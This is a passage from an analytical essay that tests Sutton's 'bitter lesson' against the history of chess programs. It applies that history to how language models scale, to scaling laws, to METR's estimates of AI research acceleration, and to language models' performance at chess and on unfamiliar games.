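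Brooks also objected to the electricity and money that computation requires. He wrote that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain runs on 20. He added that training was becoming too expensive for universities, and that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips that Sutton relies on, was slowing down. Nielsen agreed about the slowdown but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. He also thought organisations would become willing to spend far more on training, though he acknowledged that this isn't about cheaper computation. This second point supports part of Brooks's objection, because progress would then depend on larger budgets. Jones's comparison of training and search suggests that whether the expense is worthwhile for a chess program depends on how much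 people will use it.

### Examples chosen after the result

All of Sutton's examples are successes for computation, and he chose them after the results were known. Nielsen points out that nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators by training a neural network. He adds that better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large whole numbers than faster computers have. One could reply that these are not problems in artificial intelligence, but Nielsen thinks this avoids the objection by reserving the term for problems that traditional programming handles badly.

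Nim is a similar example among games, since no extra computation can improve on its binary rule. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that the lesson applies mostly where knowledge of a problem "is weak or hard to express mathematically". Chess is that kind of problem, as Deep Thought's team found when experts tried to improve its evaluation function.

"General method" is also a vague term. Alpha-beta works in any two-player game where both sides see everything, but Deep Blue ran it on hundreds of chips that could only play chess. PARADISE searched too, though it relied mainly on patterns. No result can count against the bitter lesson if people can call a program "search" when it wins and "knowledge" when it loses.

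Researchers can avoid this by saying in advance what would count as general. Sutton's criterion is that a method keeps improving as computation becomes very large, and researchers can measure that without knowing which method will win. Heinz found that the gains from deeper search shrank in Fritz 6, while Jones found that the gains from adding computation to AlphaZero's method in Hex stayed steady until play was almost perfect. The two results aren't directly comparable because the games are different, but they show that Sutton's criterion can be tested.

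Levinson and colleagues describe another test, which David Wilkins proposed in 1991. He suggested a tournament in which programs would receive the rules of a new game only at the start of the match. He expected brute force to do badly, because nobody could tune its evaluation function beforehand. AlphaZero came fairly close to passing this test when it learned three games with the same settings. But it trained for hours on thousands of chips for each game, and Wilkins wanted programs to learn under time limits during the event.

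### A forecast, advice and a claim about intelligence

Some recent disagreement about the bitter lesson comes from reading it in different ways. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) attacks the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", which it treats as a popular belief that grew out of Sutton's essay, perhaps through misreading. It accepts that scale is essential but argues that it is not enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but still argues for specialised systems, since a system can specialise without anyone building in knowledge of its subject. AlphaZero's chess network, which can only play chess, is an example.

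The chess record most strongly supports the bitter lesson as a forecast of which methods will eventually perform best. Stockfish provides a test of that forecast because it still used a hand-written evaluation function when Sutton wrote the essay, and its developers had abandoned that function completely by 2024. Deep Blue and AlphaZero cannot test it, since Sutton already knew about them. However, hand-written evaluation lasted more than twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, and, as Nielsen complains, Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100.

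That makes the lesson much less reliable as advice about what to work on now. Levinson's Morph roughly followed Sutton's recommendation by learning chess from its own games, with very little built in. Early versions occasionally beat novice tournament players, but then progress stalled. AlphaZero appeared 26 years after Levinson presented Morph to the 1991 panel, far longer than a typical research project lasts. A team that wanted to beat Kasparov in 1997 was right to hire grandmasters. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it that year.

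In other areas the wait can be short. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to have to design how groups of AI agents divide their work, much as managers organise a company. Within about a year he decided he had been wrong, because the agents could learn to organise the work themselves. He says elaborate step-by-step prompts became unnecessary in the same way. His examples are informal observations, but they suggest that the value of the advice depends on how soon sufficient computation will be available.

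Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only methods for discovery. He wants agents "that can discover like we can". Chess offers little evidence for this view of intelligence, because a chess program starts with exact rules and gets a clear result at the end of every game. Katherine Bailey responded to Sutton and Brooks in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019). *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter that reviewed the debate, explains her title. In speech recognition and computer vision, what researchers measure is close to what they want, but if their real goal is to "solve intelligence", a better score may teach them the wrong thing.

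The researchers Sutton describes as bad losers after Deep Blue's 1997 victory had a better case than he allows. They said, correctly, that brute force was not how people played chess. They also said that it was not a general strategy, and full-width search never produced a strong Go program.

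## How far the chess record applies to language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. Companies have spent years giving these models more computation. People disagree about whether this will produce general capability, much as they once disagreed about whether faster search would produce a chess champion.

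Chess made it unusually easy to turn computation into strength. Playing strength rose fairly smoothly with the logarithm of computing power, and the rating measured exactly what programmers wanted. The rules made it trivial to determine who had won, and nobody needed the program to do anything besides win. Language models meet some of these conditions much better than they meet others.

### What "scale alone" means

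A language model can use extra computation at several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training adjusts its weights according to each attempt's score. The finished model can also write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This last use resembles a chess program's search during a game, while the other two resemble the training of AlphaZero's network.

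"Scale alone" can mean more pretraining in the narrow sense, with a larger network and more text but the same method, or more computation of any kind in the broad sense. Companies have already moved beyond the narrow sense. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that, according to online accounts, companies were using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

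Someone who predicted in 2020 that larger pretraining would be enough can't count the later gains from reinforcement learning as a success, because researchers had to work out how to apply it. In the broad sense of scaling, almost any progress can count, because every training method uses computation. Sutskever raised this problem when he asked of a wholly new training method, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

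### Three positions

The writer Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* was an early statement of the view that scale is enough. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can keep training larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that he still held a similar view, which he had written down in 2017. He thinks clever techniques matter little compared with a few inputs, including computing power, data, training time and an objective that can absorb more of them. He includes reinforcement learning, so he holds the broad version of the view. Both men assume that somebody has already found a suitable architecture and objective.

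Sutskever thinks scale helps but new ideas are needed. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought the field was returning to research "just with big computers". He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

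He also doubted that finding the missing ideas would require the largest computers. The 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet used two graphics processors, and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Telling a good idea from the ones that fail may therefore take much more computing power than finding it. Chess had a similar problem, since alpha-beta and learned evaluation both existed decades before computers were fast enough to show how well these methods worked.

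Richard Sutton thinks that language models are the wrong thing to scale. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he argued that they learn what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen if they acted. They have no goal in the outside world, so nothing in ordinary use tells them that an answer was wrong. They use massive computation, as his 2019 essay recommended, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson, on the losing side. (He did not treat the lesson as a law. He called it an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.)

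Patel replied that human text could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton accepted that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who started with human knowledge had always become locked into it. Patel still disagreed in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), arguing that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other.

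Go supports both of them. AlphaGo's training on human games shows that imitation can be a useful first step, while DeepMind's later version trained without them and was stronger, as Sutton would expect. But learning from nothing is much easier in a board game. Two programs that play at random still finish the game, and one usually wins, so even the first games contain something to learn from. If a language model has to write a ten-token answer, choosing each token from 50,000, and only one answer is right, writing at random will succeed about once in 10^47 attempts. Imitating people gets a language model past this problem, which AlphaZero didn't have.

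### A survey with no date

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked researchers about scaling as part of a study of the field's future. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that a panel of 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, alongside a survey of 475 people. According to van der Weij's summary, 67 percent of the respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. Seventy-six percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI).

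If the respondents were a random sample of researchers, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The wording of the question is a bigger problem. The chess experts at Edmonton in 1989 each named a year, so anyone could later check how far off they were. The AAAI question had no date, and people disagree much more about what would count as AGI than about what counts as beating a chess champion.

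The question covered the method as well as the result, which makes it harder to score. If the Edmonton experts had been asked whether scaling up current approaches would beat Kasparov, both sides could have claimed to be right, because Deep Blue used far more chips than Deep Thought but also had thousands of hand-chosen evaluation features. John McCarthy's 1989 forecast is a better model for such a question because it specified both the methods and a deadline.

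The survey is also old for this field. Its respondents answered when models trained to reason at length were new, and "current approaches" now include methods that few of them had seen in use. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but the chess forecasts give little reason to treat expert doubt as a reliable guide. Hyatt, who knew as much about chess programs as anyone, forecast a date that was at least 13 years too late.

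### Scaling laws for language models

The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one quarter, its loss on the token is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that language models' loss fell smoothly as a power of the computation used, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent. Some of their trends held over more than seven powers of ten, a far wider range than any chess experiment covered. They advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on a larger network, increasing its size in proportion to the computation raised to the power 0.73. With ten times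 the computation, the best network would be 5.4 times as large.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that this advice was wrong. The network and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for a network only 3.2 times as large. (For board games, Neumann and Gros found a factor of about four.) One of Hoffmann's fitted formulas was

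L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training tokens. The formula can be tried on two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same amount of computation, and on a larger model that nobody trained.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
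| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's computation | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, but it had a lower loss and did better on a wide range of tests. Kaplan's curve was smooth, but it described only one way of training, and another way gave better results with the same compute. Chess programs likewise played better on the same hardware whenever someone improved the search.

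The constant 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, much as perfect play is the highest possible standard in chess. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. By this formula, ten times Chinchilla's computation removes about 29 percent of the loss above 1.69. The next tenfold increase removes a similar fraction of a smaller remainder, so pretraining also has diminishing returns, at least as measured by loss.

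Developers now also follow other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four of them, including the "time horizon" from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and an index that combines many benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which a model succeeds half the time. On three of the four measures, progress had sped up relative to a straight line fitted from 2023 onward. The best fit used two lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for all other models. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest, although other curves fitted nearly as well.

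More computation doesn't seem to explain that change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, cites earlier work showing that computation and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. The post argues that horizons then grew faster although spending on computation did not, and credits reinforcement learning, which at first used only a fraction of all training computation. If horizons grow tenfold in a year while computation grows 3.5-fold, each doubling of computation goes with almost two doublings of the horizon, up from one.

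The leading chess program's rating rose in nearly a straight line for decades, through several changes of method, so extrapolation gave roughly the right date. But extrapolating from 2023 would have underestimated the progress of language models. The same post guessed that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027 but allowed that it might speed up, which it did, at least at Anthropic.

### What the scores stand for

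A chess rating directly measures what the programmers wanted, which was to win games. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text, but people want models to write programs, diagnose illnesses or make discoveries. A fall in the loss from 1.94 to 1.86 doesn't show which new tasks a model will be able to do.

Benchmarks come closer to the goal, but developers can train for them. Sutskever described how this might happen without any intent to cheat. In pretraining, developers used all the text they could get, so they had little to choose. In reinforcement learning they have to choose the tasks, and a team that wants good benchmark results at launch will tend to choose tasks that resemble the benchmarks. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who does very well after 100 hours. He and Patel expected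 the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models were a more extreme version of the first.

Chess programmers overfitted too, as Deep Thought's team did when fitting the program's weights, but they could catch the mistake by playing some games. Someone who suspects a language model of overfitting has to find a test its developers did not anticipate, and then another once the developers have trained for the first.

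### Proofs and other tasks

Language models have made their most striking advances where answers are easy to check. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. In December, a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital.

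All three projects used computers to check the proofs or their main theorems. The smoothing and Riemann proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This makes mathematics resemble chess, because the rules are exact, a program can test its work repeatedly, and trying an unattractive idea requires only computation. Sutton had already told Patel in 2025, after models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions was like standard planning, while the consequences of actions in the physical world had to be learned from experience.

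But a proof checker doesn't make mathematics as easy to search as chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, while a proof can go in endlessly many directions, so full-width search would be hopeless. There is also no simple measure, like a count of material in chess, to show whether a partial proof is any good. The models had to select promising lines, as Herbert Simon wanted chess programs to do, and they learned how from human writing and practice. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that learned systems can only repeat what people have already worked out.

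It is much harder to say how much of this success came from scale. Measuring this would take an experiment like the one Hippke ran with Stockfish, giving an older model the newer one's computing power and vice versa. The projects also relied on people to different degrees. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in November 2026 as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

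Progress has been slower on tasks that are hard to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. They tested whether leading AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The experiment predates the proofs by several months, and they plan to repeat it with better models. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

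Sutskever gave a reason why open-ended work might be harder to learn. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Chess programs get this early warning from the evaluation function, which reinforcement learning researchers call a value function. Sutskever expected a good value function to make training on long tasks more efficient, but thought models could eventually learn the same things without one. If he is right, the lack of a good evaluation function makes open-ended tasks slower to learn but not impossible.

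### Scale and method at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

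Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the data also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not hold for messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors.

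METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 percent of it. If so, most of the speed-up came from better methods that AI helped people find.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to train finished models, and he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more of this experimental computation too. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

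progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

Labour here includes research by both people and AI, and computation means only what they use for research. If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress is 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its experimental computation, progress is twice as fast, and computation accounts for 45 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms. Applying this split to the 80 percent that METR attributed to AI leaves 44 percent for AI's labour. Tadepalli's own conclusion is that AI's share falls below half.

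The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress crosses this threshold when it doubles its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is automating research rather than because computation or other inputs are growing faster. She read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

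Anthropic's model Mythos raised the same question earlier in 2026, when it scored well above the previous trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations. The jump might be chance, or Anthropic might have been catching up with rivals. The company might have used an unusually large amount of training computation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. Models might be learning general skills for long tasks, or AI might be speeding up the research, though Todd doubted the latter. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as saying that people made the main research advances without much help from AI, and adds that training computation had probably grown as well. Scale and human ideas therefore probably both contributed, but there is no published figure for either.

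The same attribution problem arose with chess hardware and software, but AI models now also help to design their successors. Chess programs did almost nothing to improve the next generation until Stockfish's searches began to label positions for its networks. When a model running on thousands of processors finds a better training method, the improvement comes from both computation and a new idea, so it is unclear which deserves the credit.

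The feedback loop in AI research also makes extrapolation less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Chess has no example of such a loop. The nearest warning is the Deep Thought team's 1990 forecast, which extrapolated from speed and was five years too early, though sceptical forecasts could miss by much more.

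### Language models at the chessboard

Chess tests how well a language model's ability transfers, since few people would build one to play it. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher played OpenAI's models against chess programs. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, he rated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text, at about 1750. That is between the ratings of Mac Hack in 1967 and Belle in 1983, although the scales differ. The model attempted an illegal move in 16 percent of its games. Models tuned for conversation, including the newer and generally more capable GPT-4, did worse.

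*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) mentions that GPT-4's pretraining text included chess games between players rated at least 1800. If the 1750-rated model had similar data, it was trained to predict the moves of fairly good players and played slightly worse than they did. In that case, its rating doesn't show that general training produced chess skill as a by-product.

A network needs far less computation to reach that level if it learns only chess. Adam Karvonen trained a network with 50 million weights on only the written moves of chess games. After about a day on four consumer graphics cards, it played at a rating of about 1300. He could also read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, although he had never shown it a board. Ruoss and colleagues' grandmaster-level network had only 270 million weights. GPT-3, the published predecessor of Acher's best model,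 had 175 billion, about 650 times as many.

Reasoning at length did not immediately make general models strong chess players. In August 2025, Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight of them. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 4–0 in the final, but another entrant, Kimi K2, lost every game of its match because it kept proposing illegal moves. Later that year, *LLM CHESS*, a test of more than 50 models, found that many struggled to finish a game or to consistently beat an opponent that moved at random.

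In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported that two of its Gemini 3 models led Kaggle's chess ratings. It said that, unlike programs such as Stockfish, which examine millions of positions, the models relied on recognising patterns and considered few moves. Simon thought a chess program should work this way. The ratings compare language models only with one another, so they don't show how the models would do against people.

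The models in these tests are older than the ones that produced the proofs, so their ratings are weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026. Still, progress in mathematics, where companies trained models heavily, did not bring comparable progress in chess over the same period. That is evidence against the strongest hopes for transfer between fields, but it doesn't show that the models lack general capability. Many excellent mathematicians play chess badly, and Chase and Simon's work suggests this is because a master needs tens of thousands of patterns that are useful for little else.

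A general model that can write and run programs can also compensate for its weakness at chess in a way that a person sitting at a board cannot. It can write an alpha-beta search with a simple evaluation function and use it to choose moves. Brute force would then be one tool of a general system, which is closer to what Shannon hoped would come from computer chess than Deep Blue was.

### Unfamiliar games

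Sutton told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", meaning that training in one situation wasn't improving what a system does in others. He argued that the standard training method finds a solution to the problems it is trained on, but nothing in the method favours solutions that also work on other problems. When a model does generalise well, he said, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did. Patel offered coding as a counterexample, since models were getting better at choosing designs that programmers liked, even where many designs would work. Sutton did not accept this, and complained that nobody knows what a large model has already been trained on, which makes such cases hard to interpret.

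A fairer test would use tasks that no model could have practised. David Wilkins's proposed tournament of new games was an early example, and ARC-AGI-3, a current benchmark, is stricter. It puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like settings without instructions, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 took first place on July 24, 2026, with 30.2 percent, and solved five tasks that no earlier model had solved.

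That is real progress on something much closer to transfer than chess is, though the problem is further from solved than the proofs might suggest. AlphaZero could not have done as much without the rules, since a language model has to start making sense of an ARC-AGI-3 game from its first few moves.
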